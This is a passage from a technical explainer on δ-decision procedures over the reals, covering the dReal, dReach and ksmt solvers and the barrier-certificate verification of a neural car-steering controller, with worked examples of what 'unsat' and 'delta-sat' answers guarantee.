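A program can compute a to any precision because the maximum or minimum of a computable function over a bounded interval is computable. The algorithm computes a with an error below δ/4 and compares the result with −δ/2. If the result is at least −δ/2, then a is above −3δ/4, and the weakening is true. If the result is below −δ/2, then a is below −δ/4, and φ is false. Gao and colleagues give this argument for the mirror-image version, where the threshold is δ/2.

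No algorithm can always decide from approximations of a whether a is negative. The theorem avoids this problem because both of its answers are correct when a lies between −δ and 0, where φ is false and its weakening is true.

For example, the sentence "some x in [−1, 1] has −x² − 10⁻⁶ ≥ 0" is false, and its number is a = −10⁻⁶. With δ = 10⁻³, the weakening requires x² ≤ 0.000999, which holds at x = 0, so both answers are permitted. The procedure above always reports that this weakening is true, but another correct program might answer "false". With δ = 10⁻⁷, the weakening requires x² ≤ −0.0000009, which is impossible, so the algorithm must answer "false". With δ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, the threshold −δ/2 equals a, and the answer depends on how the program rounds.

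### How hard the decision is

*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) gives a more direct proof for existential sentences, in which every quantifier is "there is". Suppose the sentence is a list of equations that must all hold at some point of a box. The algorithm covers the box with a grid so fine that every point in the box has a nearby grid point where the value of each function in the equations differs by at most δ/4. It then evaluates the functions at each grid point to within δ/8.

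If all the computed values at some grid point are below δ/2 in absolute value, the exact values there are below 5δ/8, so "delta-sat" is correct. Otherwise, at every grid point some function has absolute value at least 3δ/8. This can drop by at most δ/4 between grid points, so at every point of the box some function has absolute value at least δ/8, and "unsat" is correct.

With six variables and a spacing of 2⁻¹⁰ of each variable's range, the grid has more than 10¹⁸ points. But 66 bits can identify any one of them, and checking a single point is quick if the functions are easy to evaluate. The problem is therefore in NP, the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For existential sentences with addition, multiplication, exponentials and sine, the δ-decision problem is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in NP.

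To prove hardness, Gao and colleagues translate formulas of propositional logic, whose variables are only true or false, into formulas over the reals. Each variable becomes a number x between −2 and 2, with x > 0 for "true" and x < −1 for "false". These two conditions cannot both hold even when loosened by δ < 1/2, so the translation has a δ-solution only if the original formula has a solution.

Each switch between "there is" and "for all" raises the difficulty by one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts with P and NP and lies within PSPACE. If the functions include solutions of Lipschitz differential equations, the problem is PSPACE-complete no matter how often the quantifiers alternate. Computing the solution of even one such equation to a given precision can be this hard.

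These results limit how deeply a sentence may nest its functions. Starting from 3 and squaring 40 times gives a number with about 500 billion digits, although the expression is short. Gao and colleagues therefore fix the set of functions in advance, including any compositions, and measure only how the difficulty grows with the rest of the sentence.

### Sentences that need both bounds and slack

The theorem fails if we drop either the bounds on the variables or the slack. To prove this, Gao and colleagues assign each Turing machine M a number a_M, which is 2^(1−T) if M halts at step T and 0 if M never halts. This number is computable because simulating M for k + 1 steps gives a_M to within 2⁻ᵏ.

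The sentence "a_M = 0" has no variables, so it is trivially bounded, but an algorithm that decided it exactly for every M would solve the halting problem. With δ = 10⁻⁶, we simulate M for 20 steps. If M halts in that time, the sentence is false. Otherwise a_M is at most 2⁻²⁰, which is less than 10⁻⁶, so the weakening is true.

Even with slack, the problem is undecidable if variables can be arbitrarily large. The sentence "there is an x with a_M · x = 1" is true if M halts, because x can be 2^(T−1). If M never halts, the left side is always 0, so the sentence remains false with any slack below 1. Deciding such sentences with that slack would therefore solve the halting problem. If we require x to be at most 1,000,000, the sentence is true only if M halts within 20 steps, which we can check.

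The constants a_M are artificial. Gao and colleagues left open whether the same limits apply to sentences with only addition, multiplication and sine, but they thought it plausible and expected exact truth to be undecidable for bounded existential sentences of this kind. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, however, exact truth is decidable for these bounded sentences, because they apply sine only to numbers from a bounded interval. For these functions, the clearest advantage of δ-decisions is that they do not depend on an unproved conjecture and have a known complexity.

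### Testing for robustness

A sentence is δ-robust if it is true or its δ-weakening is false. If we know that φ is δ-robust, the algorithm decides whether φ is true, because φ is then true whenever its δ-weakening is true.

Under this definition, every true sentence is δ-robust for all δ, but a false sentence may not be. "Some x in [−1, 1] has −x² ≥ 0" is true, and therefore δ-robust, even though only x = 0 satisfies the inequality. Its negation, "all x in [−1, 1] have x² > 0", is false, but its weakening requires only x² > −δ, which always holds. The negation is therefore not δ-robust for any δ.

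A false bounded sentence without strict inequalities always has a negative a, so it is δ-robust for some δ, but we may not know how small δ has to be. We can run both versions of the algorithm with δ = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on until one of them answers "true" or "false". This eventually happens unless a = 0, so the method is a quasi-decision procedure.

Gao and colleagues show that no general test for δ-robustness exists. Suppose we had such a test for a class of sentences. If a sentence φ failed the test, it would be false, since all true sentences are δ-robust. If φ passed, we could use the δ-decision algorithm to determine whether it is true. The test would therefore let us decide exact truth for the class, so if exact truth is undecidable, δ-robustness is too.

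For example, with δ = 10⁻⁶, the sentence "a_M = 0" is not δ-robust exactly when M halts after more than 20 steps. For sentences about polynomials, Tarski's algorithm can test δ-robustness, because "if the weakening of φ is true, then φ is true" is itself a sentence about polynomials.

### From formulas back to trajectories

To express that a map f leads from x to y in k steps, we introduce a variable for each intermediate state and write x₁ = f(x), x₂ = f(x₁) and so on, up to y = f(xₖ₋₁). The δ-weakening allows an error of up to δ in each equation, which has the same effect as noise of up to δ at each step.

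If we instead write the k steps as the single equation y = f(f(...f(x)...)), the weakening allows an error only at the end. For a piecewise-affine map, the formula must also state which region each point lies in. The weakening loosens these conditions too, but noise in the motion does not. In *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2018) write each stretch of continuous motion as one equation between its first and last states. Their weakening lets the end of each stretch shift by up to δ, while an ε-perturbed flow allows an error in the velocity at every moment.

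Under the map x + x², capped at 1/2, a system that starts at −1/2 never reaches the unsafe states from 1/4 to 1/2, so the sentence "the state is unsafe after k steps" is false for every k. The sentence's number a is essentially minus the smallest noise that would make it true, which is about −10⁻⁵ for 1,000 steps and −10⁻⁷ for 10,000 steps. For any given k, a small enough δ forces the answer "false", but no single δ does so for every k, because the weakening is true once k is large enough.

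Blanc and Bournez connect robust systems with δ-decisions using regions that steps with noise below some ε cannot leave. They call reachability "ε-far" from true if such a region separates the start from the target. A system is then robust exactly if reachability is always either true or ε-far from true. This resembles δ-robustness, where a sentence is true or false by a margin, but here the same margin must work for all k. In the x + x² example, no margin works for all k, so the system is not robust.

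Blanc and Bournez also point out that their results cannot be expressed in the logic of Gao and colleagues. A bounded sentence can state that a system reaches a target within 1,000 steps, but "after some number of steps" needs a variable without an upper limit. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) therefore applies the theorem to bounded reachability. Gao, Kong and Clarke found the same limit for stability, the property that trajectories starting near an equilibrium stay near it. The δ-version of the problem is decidable with a time limit. Without one, an algorithm can test longer and longer times and stop if it finds an instability under perturbation, but it can never confirm that the system is stable.

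A bounded sentence can still prove safety for unlimited time if it describes a region that the system cannot leave. For the halving map on [0, 1], with start 0.8 and target 0.9, we can look for a region of the form x ≤ p:

there is a p in [0, 1] with p ≥ 0.8 and p < 0.9, such that all x in [0, 1] satisfy x > p or x/2 ≤ p.

The number for this sentence is a = 0.05, given by p = 0.85. With δ = 0.01, the mirror-image algorithm must answer "true", which proves that the system never reaches 0.9, however long it runs. The sentence fixes the region's shape in advance because its variables stand for numbers, not arbitrary sets. So if the algorithm had answered that the strengthening is false, a region of another shape might still exist.

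## dReal: how the solver searches and what its answers guarantee

dReal is an open-source program that makes δ-decisions about formulas over the reals. For a formula that asks whether a solution exists, it answers "unsat" if there is none and "delta-sat" if the δ-weakening has one. The project has been active since 2012, according to *Descriptive Control Theory* (Gao, 2014). An "unsat" answer is exact, provided the program has no bugs. A "delta-sat" answer can have several causes, and its meaning depends on how the user wrote the formula.

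### Shrinking and splitting boxes

The grid in the NP proof can have more than 10¹⁸ points for six variables. dReal avoids checking so many points by discarding whole boxes at a time.

Suppose we want to solve y = x² and x + y = 1, with x and y between 0 and 2. The solver keeps an interval for each variable and uses each equation to narrow the intervals, a method called interval constraint propagation. Since x and y are both at least 0, the equation x + y = 1 implies that both are at most 1. Neither equation narrows the intervals any further, so the solver splits the box at x = 0.5 and examines the halves separately.

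In the half with x ≤ 0.5, the equation y = x² implies that y is at most 0.25, but x + y = 1 requires y to be at least 0.5. No value of y satisfies both, so the solver discards this half.

In the other half, the solver applies the two equations in turn.

| Round | y, from y = 1 − x | x, from y = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.293 to 0.5 | 0.541 to 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.293 to 0.459 | 0.541 to 0.677 |
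| 4 | 0.323 to 0.459 | 0.568 to 0.677 |
| … | … | … |
| 10 | 0.365 to 0.403 | 0.604 to 0.635 |

The intervals narrow around the solution, x ≈ 0.618 and y ≈ 0.382. Each round cuts the width of the box by about a fifth. If propagation stalls while the box is still too large, the solver splits it again.

The search ends when every interval is shorter than a width w that depends on δ. For δ = 0.001, w = 0.0002 is small enough here. In a box of that size, x² varies by less than 0.0008 and y by less than 0.0002, so y − x² varies by less than 0.001. The box reaches this size after about 34 rounds, and every point in it then satisfies both equations to within 0.001. The solver answers "delta-sat" and returns the box, without checking whether it contains an exact solution.

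Rounding errors do not invalidate a refutation, because the program rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. Rounding can therefore widen an interval but never cut off a solution.

Many formulas also contain "or". Suppose we replace x + y = 1 with "x + y = 1 or x + y = 7". A Boolean solver treats each equation as a true-or-false variable, ignoring its content, and picks a set of equations that would make the whole formula true. If it picks y = x² and x + y = 7, propagation refutes this choice at once, because x + y is at most 4. The Boolean solver then rules out that combination and tries another. dReal returns "delta-sat" as soon as the box search succeeds for one combination, and "unsat" if the search refutes them all.

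### Three conditions and a missing one

Gao and colleagues analysed this search in their paper on δ-complete procedures. They state that for every δ there is a suitable width w that makes the search δ-complete if and only if the pruning step, which narrows a box using one equation f = 0, meets three conditions:

- It never enlarges a box.
- If anything is left of the box, the interval that the program computes for f over the remaining box contains 0.
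- It never removes an exact solution.

Without the first condition, the search might never end. Without the second, the pruning step for x² + 1 = 0 could shrink the interval [−1, 1] to the single point 1. The solver would then answer "delta-sat", which is wrong for every δ below 1, because x² + 1 is never less than 1. If pruning could remove solutions, it could empty every box, and the solver would always answer "unsat".

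The proof also assumes that as a box shrinks to a point, the computed interval for f shrinks to the value of f at that point. The paper's definitions omit this assumption. Suppose a program computed the interval from −100 to 100 for x² + 1 on every box, however small. This interval would contain all the values of the function, and a pruning step that never removed anything would meet all three conditions, but the search would end with a tiny box and a wrong "delta-sat". Ordinary interval arithmetic with sufficient precision satisfies the assumption for the usual functions.

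The number format sets another limit. Double-precision numbers near 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so boxes there cannot become arbitrarily small. A search that uses only these numbers cannot in general guarantee a "delta-sat" answer for δ = 10⁻²⁰, but its "unsat" answers are still correct.

### Differential equations and jumps

Most differential equations have no solution formula that the solver could evaluate on a box, so the solver can instead call a program that computes boxes guaranteed to contain all trajectories from a given box of starting states. The simplest pruning rule removes every end state outside these boxes. For example, the thermostat's temperature follows ẋ = −x while the heating is off. If it starts between 20 and 21 degrees, it is between 19.02 and 19.98 degrees 0.05 time units later. If the formula requires a temperature below 19 at that time, no value is left and the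 solver discards the box.

Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, describe dReach, a tool that translates questions about hybrid systems into formulas for dReal. The user chooses a maximum number of jumps, k, and a maximum time, M, for each stretch of continuous motion. For each stretch, the formula has variables for the first state, the last state and the duration, along with true-or-false variables that record the mode. It requires that

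- the first state of the first stretch is an initial state
- each stretch follows the differential equation of its mode
- an allowed jump connects each stretch to the next
- the last state of the last stretch is unsafe.

The tool checks one such formula for each number of jumps from 0 to k.

Some modes also restrict which states the system can be in. The thermostat's heating mode, for instance, allows no temperature above 21 degrees. The restriction must hold the whole time the system is in that mode, so the formula needs a "for all times" condition. If the model allows several velocities in the same state, the formula must also ensure that a single trajectory satisfies the restriction throughout.

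*Delta-Complete Reachability Analysis (Part I)* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) proposed a formula requiring that, for any two times, there be a pair of permitted states that the motion can connect to each other and to the ends of the stretch. But the states chosen for different pairs of times may lie on different trajectories. The 2014 paper conjectures that formulas whose variables stand only for numbers cannot express the requirement in general. Its theorem therefore assumes that, at any given time, either all trajectories from the same starting state satisfy the restriction or all of them violate it.

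One of the dReach benchmarks models the flight of a quadcopter. With four modes and three jumps, the formula contains 68 differential equations and 161 variables. At δ = 0.01, the tool returned "unsat" in 2.8 seconds on a desktop computer. A satisfiable problem of the same size took 13.8 seconds.

The number of variables is a poor predictor of running time. A model of prostate cancer treatment with only 41 variables took almost six minutes. dReach did not finish in reasonable time on a system of three polynomial differential equations, which another tool, Flow*, handled efficiently. Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the package that encloses the trajectories, which produced boxes that grew out of control, and note that a different package could be used instead.

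### Searching for a value that works in every case

So far, the solver has only had to decide whether some values satisfy a list of conditions. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the method to formulas of the form "there is an x such that for all y ...". Finding the minimum of a function f is one such problem, because we want an x such that f(x) ≤ f(y) for all y. Finding a Lyapunov function is another, because we want parameters that make the function decrease from every state in some region.

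The method combines interval propagation and numerical optimisation with a search for counterexamples. To minimise f(x) = (x − 1)² on the interval from 0 to 2, the solver might first try x = 0, where f is 1. It then searches for a counterexample, a y where f is lower, and finds, say, y = 1.5, where f is 0.25. The minimum must therefore be at an x with f(x) ≤ 0.25, which leaves only the values from 0.5 to 1.5. The solver picks a new candidate from this interval and repeats the search until it finds no more counterexamples.

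The search for counterexamples also has slack, which could cause an endless loop. The solver might accept the candidate itself as a counterexample, because f(x) is less than f(x) plus the slack. That counterexample would rule out nothing, so the solver could choose the same candidate again. The search can avoid this by requiring an improvement larger than its slack.

If the final answer is "delta-sat" with δ = 0.001, the solver has found an x whose value is within 0.001 of the minimum. This is good enough for many optimisation problems, but with a Lyapunov function the same tolerance may cause the solver to miss states where the function slightly increases.

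### What "unsat" proves

If dReal returns "unsat", the original formula has no solution, whatever the value of δ. For a dReach problem, this means the modelled system cannot reach the unsafe states with at most k jumps and at most M units of time in each stretch. The result does not cover longer runs or anything the model leaves out.

The ranges of the variables must be chosen carefully, because an "unsat" answer only rules out solutions within them. Suppose we ask whether the map x → 2x, starting from 1, exceeds 1,000 within ten steps, and we limit every variable to values between 0 and 100. The state leaves this range at the seventh step, when it reaches 128, so the formula for ten steps has no solution. The solver correctly answers "unsat", although the map reaches 1,024 at the tenth step. Changing δ doesn't help, because the weakening doesn't change the ranges. We have to choose ranges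 that contain every state the system can reach in the given time, or treat leaving the range as unsafe.

"Unsat" does not imply a safety margin either. When a system is safe but a small perturbation would make it unsafe, "unsat" and "δ-sat" are both correct, and the solver may return either one. Gao and colleagues argue that δ-decisions strengthen verification because they can reveal such systems, but an "unsat" answer does not reveal them.

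To prove that a system tolerates an error of 0.001 at each step, we can replace x₁ = f(x₀) in the formula with |x₁ − f(x₀)| ≤ 0.001. If dReal then returns "unsat", the system is safe with any errors up to that size.

### Three causes of "delta-sat"

A "delta-sat" answer means only that the loosened formula has a solution. The original formula may also have a solution, in which case the model can reach an unsafe state.

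A "delta-sat" answer can also indicate a near miss. The line y = x − 0.2501 stays below the parabola y = x², with a smallest gap of 0.0001 at x = 0.5. The curves never meet, but with δ = 0.001 the solver may still answer "delta-sat". If the formula describes a machine, a near miss is a useful warning, since the real machine will differ slightly from its model.

A "delta-sat" answer may also be an artefact of the slack. Suppose a pump moves water between two closed tanks that hold x and y cubic metres, 1 cubic metre in total. If it moves an amount q in one step, the new contents are x − q and y + q. With δ = 0.001, each equation can be off by a litre, so the loosened formula allows the total to grow by two litres per step. After 100 steps, the total can be 1.2 cubic metres. If we ask whether it can exceed 1.1, the solver may answer "delta-sat", although no fault in the pump can create water.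 The artefact disappears if we use only x and write the contents of the other tank as 1 − x.

Gao and colleagues argue that a system should count as unsafe if it is unsafe under δ-perturbations for a reasonable δ, because real systems cannot avoid slight perturbations. This is convincing for near misses but not for the water tanks, where the perturbation is physically impossible. Shmarov and Zuliani (2014) are more cautious. Their tool, ProbReach, computes the probability that a hybrid system with random initial conditions reaches an unsafe region, which it enlarges by δ. They acknowledge that this leads to false alarms but accept them because it makes the problem decidable.

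### The same δ in different formulas

Gao and colleagues emphasise that δ perturbs the description of a system, not its trajectories. It can therefore matter a lot whether the description uses one equation for each step or a single equation for all steps.

Suppose we follow the map x → 2x for ten steps from x₀ = 1. With one equation for each step, every later step doubles the errors made before it. With δ = 0.001, they add up to

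0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512) = 1.023.

If we instead substitute the steps into one another, we get the single equation x₁₀ = 1024x₀, which allows an error of only 0.001. The table compares this map with two others.

| Map | Slack in x₁₀ with ten equations | Slack in x₁₀ with one equation |
|---|---|---|
| x → 2x | 1.023 | 0.001 |
| x → x | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| x → x/2 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

These figures apply when the starting value is a constant. If the formula instead includes x₀ = 1 as a condition, the weakening loosens that condition too, which adds another 1.024 for the doubling map with ten equations.

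If we ask whether x₁₀ can be 1,025 or more, the exact answer is no, but with ten equations the solver is still allowed to answer "delta-sat". Here, interval propagation would calculate 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 and refute the formula anyway. The general guarantee does not ensure this, and in harder problems the solver may return a box that uses much of the available slack.

Substitution can slow the solver down because it repeats variables. The map x → x + x² uses x twice, so after ten substitutions the formula contains x 1,024 times. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as if it varied independently. For example, it computes the range of x − x for x between 0 and 1 as −1 to 1. Long substituted formulas therefore tend to produce wide intervals, and the solver has to split many more boxes.

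For a hybrid system, the weakening loosens the constraints on every stretch of motion and every jump. Gao and colleagues give the example of a bouncing ball. With δ = 0.01 and heights in metres, the weakened formula allows the ball to bounce a centimetre above the ground and leave each bounce 0.01 m/s too fast. Dividing one stretch of motion into ten shorter ones doesn't change the exact trajectories, but the weakened formula then allows ten errors instead of one.

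Units matter too, because multiplying an inequality by 1,000 makes the same δ 1,000 times stricter. If a robot must stay a minimum distance from a wall, δ = 0.001 allows it to be a millimetre too close when the formula uses metres, but only a micrometre when it uses millimetres. The quadcopter model contains both angles and positions. If it uses radians and metres, δ = 0.01 allows errors of about 0.6 degrees in the angles and one centimetre in the positions. To allow ten centimetres with the same error in the angles, we would divide the position equations by ten.

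A condition of the form x ≠ 3 has no effect once it is weakened. The solver treats it as "x < 3 or x > 3", which weakens to "x < 3 + δ or x > 3 − δ", and that is true for every x. If a model relies on such a condition to exclude a case, the weakened model does not exclude it.

### Checking an alarm

After a "delta-sat" answer, we can run the solver again with a smaller δ. If the new answer is "unsat", the exact model is safe. Gao and colleagues recommend this for theorem proving, where only an exact answer counts. Reducing δ from 0.005 to 0.002 in the cancer treatment model increased the running time only from 346 to 363 seconds, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of digits of precision.

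Retrying with a smaller δ does not settle the question if the weakened formula has a solution for every positive δ. For example, two points between −1 and 1 cannot be more than 2 apart, but they can be exactly 2 apart, so the solver may answer "delta-sat" however small δ is.

We can also simulate the system from a starting state in the returned box. If the simulated trajectory enters the unsafe region by more than the simulation's possible error, the violation is real. If it misses, the system might still reach the unsafe region from a different starting state.

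A formula that consists only of inequalities has an exact solution if interval arithmetic confirms all of them at one point of the box. Equations need another test, because a computed point rarely satisfies them exactly. In the first example, substituting y = x² into x + y = 1 gives x² + x − 1 = 0. The left side is about −0.0023 at x = 0.617 and about 0.0022 at x = 0.619. Since it is continuous, it is zero somewhere in between, so an exact solution exists.

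Similar tests exist for systems with as many equations as unknowns. They fail when curves touch without crossing. For example, the line y = x − 0.25 meets the parabola y = x² only at x = 0.5. The difference x² − x + 0.25 is positive on both sides of that point, so there is no sign change and the test cannot confirm the solution.

### Plans and designs

In a safety check, a solution represents unsafe behavior, so a mistaken "delta-sat" answer errs on the side of caution. The same error is dangerous when we are looking for a plan or a design, because then we want a solution to exist. Gao and colleagues also used their quadcopter model for control problems, where the question is whether the aircraft can reach a goal. A "delta-sat" answer then provides a plan that works if each equation is allowed a small error, but the exact model might have no such plan.

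Gao therefore distinguishes between using δ to weaken a formula when confirming that a property holds and using it to strengthen a formula when finding parameters. Suppose we want a starting point x between 0 and 1 that the doubling map takes to a value between 500 and 600 in ten steps. After substitution, the conditions are 1024x ≥ 500 and 1024x ≤ 600. We can tighten the limits to 500.002 and 599.998 and run the solver with δ = 0.001. If the result is "delta-sat", every point in the returned box satisfies the original conditions with at least 0.001 to spare.

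This works only for inequalities, because strengthening the equation t = 0 gives −|t| ≥ δ, which is impossible. We therefore have to remove the equations of motion by substitution, as we did here, or prove separately that a solution exists.

Another way is to treat the solver's solution as a candidate, fix its numbers, and have the solver search for a case in which the design fails. An "unsat" answer proves that the design works in every case the formula covers. Gao and colleagues describe this for invariants, and it also works for barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions, wherever the required inequalities hold with some margin.

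### Proof logs and a second solver

The guarantee for "unsat" applies to the algorithm, but the program that implements it can contain mistakes. If the pruning rule for a single function wrongly removes a solution, the program may answer "unsat" for a satisfiable formula. Nothing in the output would reveal the error, because an "unsat" answer, unlike "delta-sat", doesn't come with a box that we can examine.

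Gao reports that dReal can produce logical proofs of its answers for a theorem prover to check. For "unsat", such a proof can be a list of boxes that together cover all possible values, with a refutation of each. A checker has to repeat the interval calculations and confirm that the boxes leave no gaps, but as with a dL proof, the check does not depend on the search being correct. If the formula contains differential equations, the checker must also verify the boxes around the trajectories, which is much more work. A correct proof still does not show that the formula describes the intended system.

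The solver ksmt, introduced in *A CDCL-style calculus for solving non-linear constraints* (2019), works differently and provides another check. It separates linear conditions from nonlinear ones, picks a point that satisfies the linear ones, and tests the nonlinear ones there. If a nonlinear condition fails, ksmt adds a new linear condition that excludes a region around the point without excluding any solutions.

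The paper's example has the nonlinear condition x ≤ 1/y and the linear conditions x ≥ y/4 + 1 and x ≤ 4(y − 1). ksmt first tries x = 8/3 and y = 2, which fails because 8/3 is greater than 1/2. It then takes 19/12, the midpoint of 8/3 and 1/2, and adds the condition "x ≤ 19/12 or y ≤ 12/19". Every solution with positive y satisfies this condition, because if x > 19/12 and y > 12/19, then x > 1/y. The next point, at about (1.47, 1.63), also fails and leads to the condition that x is at most about 1.04 or y is at most about 0.96. But the linear conditions require both x and y to be at least 4/3, so ksmt has proved after only two trial points that the problem has no solution.

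Both answers of the original ksmt are exact because it uses exact real arithmetic, which computes as many digits as necessary. The drawback is that it may run forever. *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints* (Brauße, Korovin and colleagues, 2021) adds "delta-sat" as a third answer and proves that this version always stops on bounded problems. At each trial point, the solver computes the nonlinear functions to within δ/4. Either the point satisfies the loosened conditions, or the solver can exclude all points within some fixed distance r of it. Later trial points must then be at least r away, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many of them.

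To find a suitable r, the solver would normally need a bound on how fast each function can change anywhere in the region. Brauße and colleagues also give a version that instead records how many digits of the trial point the calculation needed. Where a function changes slowly, a few digits are enough, and the solver can exclude a larger region.

The definition ksmt uses loosens only the nonlinear conditions. The ten equations for the doubling map are linear, so ksmt allows no error in them, and the slack of 1.023 disappears. The equations for the water tanks are linear too, so ksmt would not raise the false alarm about the total.

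The two versions of ksmt behave differently on the first example, y = x² and x + y = 1. The solution, x = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, is irrational, but ksmt tries only fractions. The original version runs forever because it can neither find the solution nor refute the formula. The version with δ eventually tries a fraction close enough to the solution and answers "delta-sat".

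## A neural steering controller checked with a barrier certificate

A neural network is a long formula, so dReal can check a system that a network controls. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) does this for a simulated car that follows a straight path. It uses three "unsat" answers from dReal to prove that the car never strays far from the path, however long it drives.

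### The car and its network

The model is a Dubins car, which drives at a constant speed V and steers by setting its turn rate u. On a straight path, only two numbers matter: the distance d from the path and the angle θ between the path's direction and the car's. The equations for these two errors simplify to

ḋ = V sin θ,  θ̇ = −u.

The network computes u from d and θ using one hidden layer of N neurons. Each neuron multiplies d and θ by separate weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. An output neuron combines the N results in the same way. The network has 4N + 1 parameters, which is 41 for ten neurons and 4,001 for a thousand.

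Tuncali and colleagues trained the network with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that tries parameter settings in simulation and draws the next generation from around the best ones. For the ten-neuron network, they ran up to 50 generations of 152 settings each. They scored each setting by summing 100d² + 100,000θ² + 100u² over all time steps and adding a penalty for finishing far from the end of the path, so lower scores were better. A low score shows that the car did well in the simulated drives, but not that it is safe from every starting state.

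In the safety question, the car starts with d between −1 and 1 and θ between −11.25° and 11.25°. It is unsafe if d goes beyond ±5 or if θ goes beyond a limit just below 90° in either direction.

### A candidate from simulations

To prove safety, Tuncali and colleagues look for a barrier certificate, here a function B with three properties:

1. B ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B > 0 at every unsafe state.
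3. Wherever B = 0, the motion makes B decrease, so Ḃ < 0.

To become unsafe, a trajectory from a starting state would have to cross the level B = 0 upwards, which the third property forbids.

The barrier function B has the form W − ℓ, where W is a quadratic function such as ad² + bdθ + cθ² and ℓ is a positive number. The coefficients of W come from simulating the car from random states and requiring W to be positive and to decrease along each simulated trajectory. These requirements are linear in a, b and c, so a linear program can find suitable values quickly.

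A controller with a single neuron is simple enough to follow by hand. Let V = 1 and u = tanh(d + 2θ), with θ in radians. W then changes at the rate

Ẇ = (2ad + bθ) sin θ − (bd + 2cθ) tanh(d + 2θ).

Suppose the first candidate is W = 3d² + 2dθ + θ². It decreases near the path, for instance at a rate of about 1.5 at d = 1 and θ = 0, but at d = 5 and θ = 1 it increases at a rate of about 14.9. If the solver returns this second state, a simulation from there adds new requirements, the first of which is roughly 8.4a − 4.2b − 2c < 0. The function W = d² + dθ + 2.5θ² satisfies this one and decreases everywhere in the safe rectangle except at d = θ = 0, where the car is on course.

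### Three searches for a violation

A barrier certificate must have its properties at all states, whereas dReal's basic question is whether some state satisfies a formula. Tuncali and colleagues therefore ask dReal for a state that violates a property:

- Is there a safe state outside the starting rectangle where Ẇ ≥ −10⁻⁶?
- Is there a starting state with W > ℓ?
- Is there an unsafe state with W ≤ ℓ?

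If the answer to the first question is "unsat", W decreases everywhere between the starting rectangle and the unsafe region. The question leaves out the starting rectangle because W does not change at the state d = θ = 0 inside it, so the formula would always have a solution there. The certificate only needs W to decrease on the curve W = ℓ, which surrounds the starting rectangle.

An "unsat" answer to the second question proves that all starting states lie inside this curve, and an "unsat" answer to the third proves that all unsafe states lie outside it. If either check fails, the program tries another ℓ. In the one-neuron example, any ℓ between about 1.3 and 5.5 works. With ℓ = 4, the car never gets more than 2.2 units from the path or turns more than 77° away from it.

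The formulas describe single states, not trajectories, so dReal does not have to solve a differential equation and the formulas contain no time limit. The proof therefore covers unlimited time, unlike a dReach result.

In these questions, the slack δ can add false violations but cannot hide real ones. In the weakened form of the first question, a state counts as a violation if Ẇ ≥ −10⁻⁶ − δ. If W decreases at a rate of only 0.0005 somewhere, dReal with δ = 0.001 may report a false alarm there. In the one-neuron example, W decreases at a rate of at least 0.1 outside the starting rectangle, so dReal with δ = 0.001 must answer "unsat". If we instead asked dReal to find a W with the three properties, the safety claim would depend on a "delta-sat" answer, and the slack could hide a real violation.

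The certificate also tolerates some noise ε in the motion. In the one-neuron example with ℓ = 4, errors of up to 0.2 in the velocity of (d, θ) cannot push the car across the curve. The queries of Tuncali and colleagues guarantee only that the certificate decreases at a rate above 10⁻⁶, so the noise their certificates provably tolerate may be tiny.

### False alarms in the loop

After a "delta-sat" answer, the program simulates the car from the reported state, adds the resulting requirements to the linear program and computes a new candidate. A false alarm adds a round and may discard a candidate that was good enough, but it cannot lead to a wrong proof, because the search produces a certificate only after an "unsat" answer.

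Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, use a similar loop in which the barrier itself is a neural network. They run dReal with δ = 10⁻⁶ and add false counterexamples to the training data, which they say makes the next candidate more robust. If the solver times out on the condition B = 0, they replace it with |B| < 0.05. This wider band is easier to search but can produce more false alarms. An "unsat" result for the band also covers the original condition, because the band contains every point where B = 0.

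Either loop may fail to find a certificate, even if one exists. The linear program may have no solution for the chosen form of W, and a network may keep failing at new states. Peruffo and colleagues ran their software 100 times on each of eight benchmarks and found a certificate every time.

Their third condition requires only Ḃ ≤ 0 where B = 0, which is too weak. Suppose a point moves along a line with ẋ = 1, starts at or below −1 and is unsafe from 1 upwards. The function B = x³ is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe region. Where B = 0, its rate of change 3x² is also 0, so B meets the condition, yet the point moves into the unsafe region. The strict inequality that Tuncali and colleagues use rules out this function.

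### Run times and caveats

Tuncali and colleagues tested networks of twelve sizes. The table shows averages over 30 runs with different initial simulations for six of these sizes.

| Neurons | Rounds | dReal time per check of W's decrease (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 55 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 380 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19 | 76 |
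| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50 | 153 |

The check took far longer with 300 neurons than with 1,000. Tuncali and colleagues attribute such cases to dReal's search heuristics, which usually work well but can be slow. The state has two coordinates, so the solver only has to divide up a rectangle, even with 1,000 neurons.

The researchers describe the study as a first attempt and caution that they had not applied the method to real designs. They trained the network on a path with corners, but the proof covers only a straight path, and they checked only informally that the network handled other paths. The car moves at a constant speed, and the model leaves out its mass and tyres.

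The simulations ran in MATLAB, which may compute tanh slightly differently from dReal. This does not affect the proof, because the simulations are used only to find candidates. But the proof assumes that the car's computer uses exactly the weights and functions in dReal's formulas.

### Why tanh calls for slack

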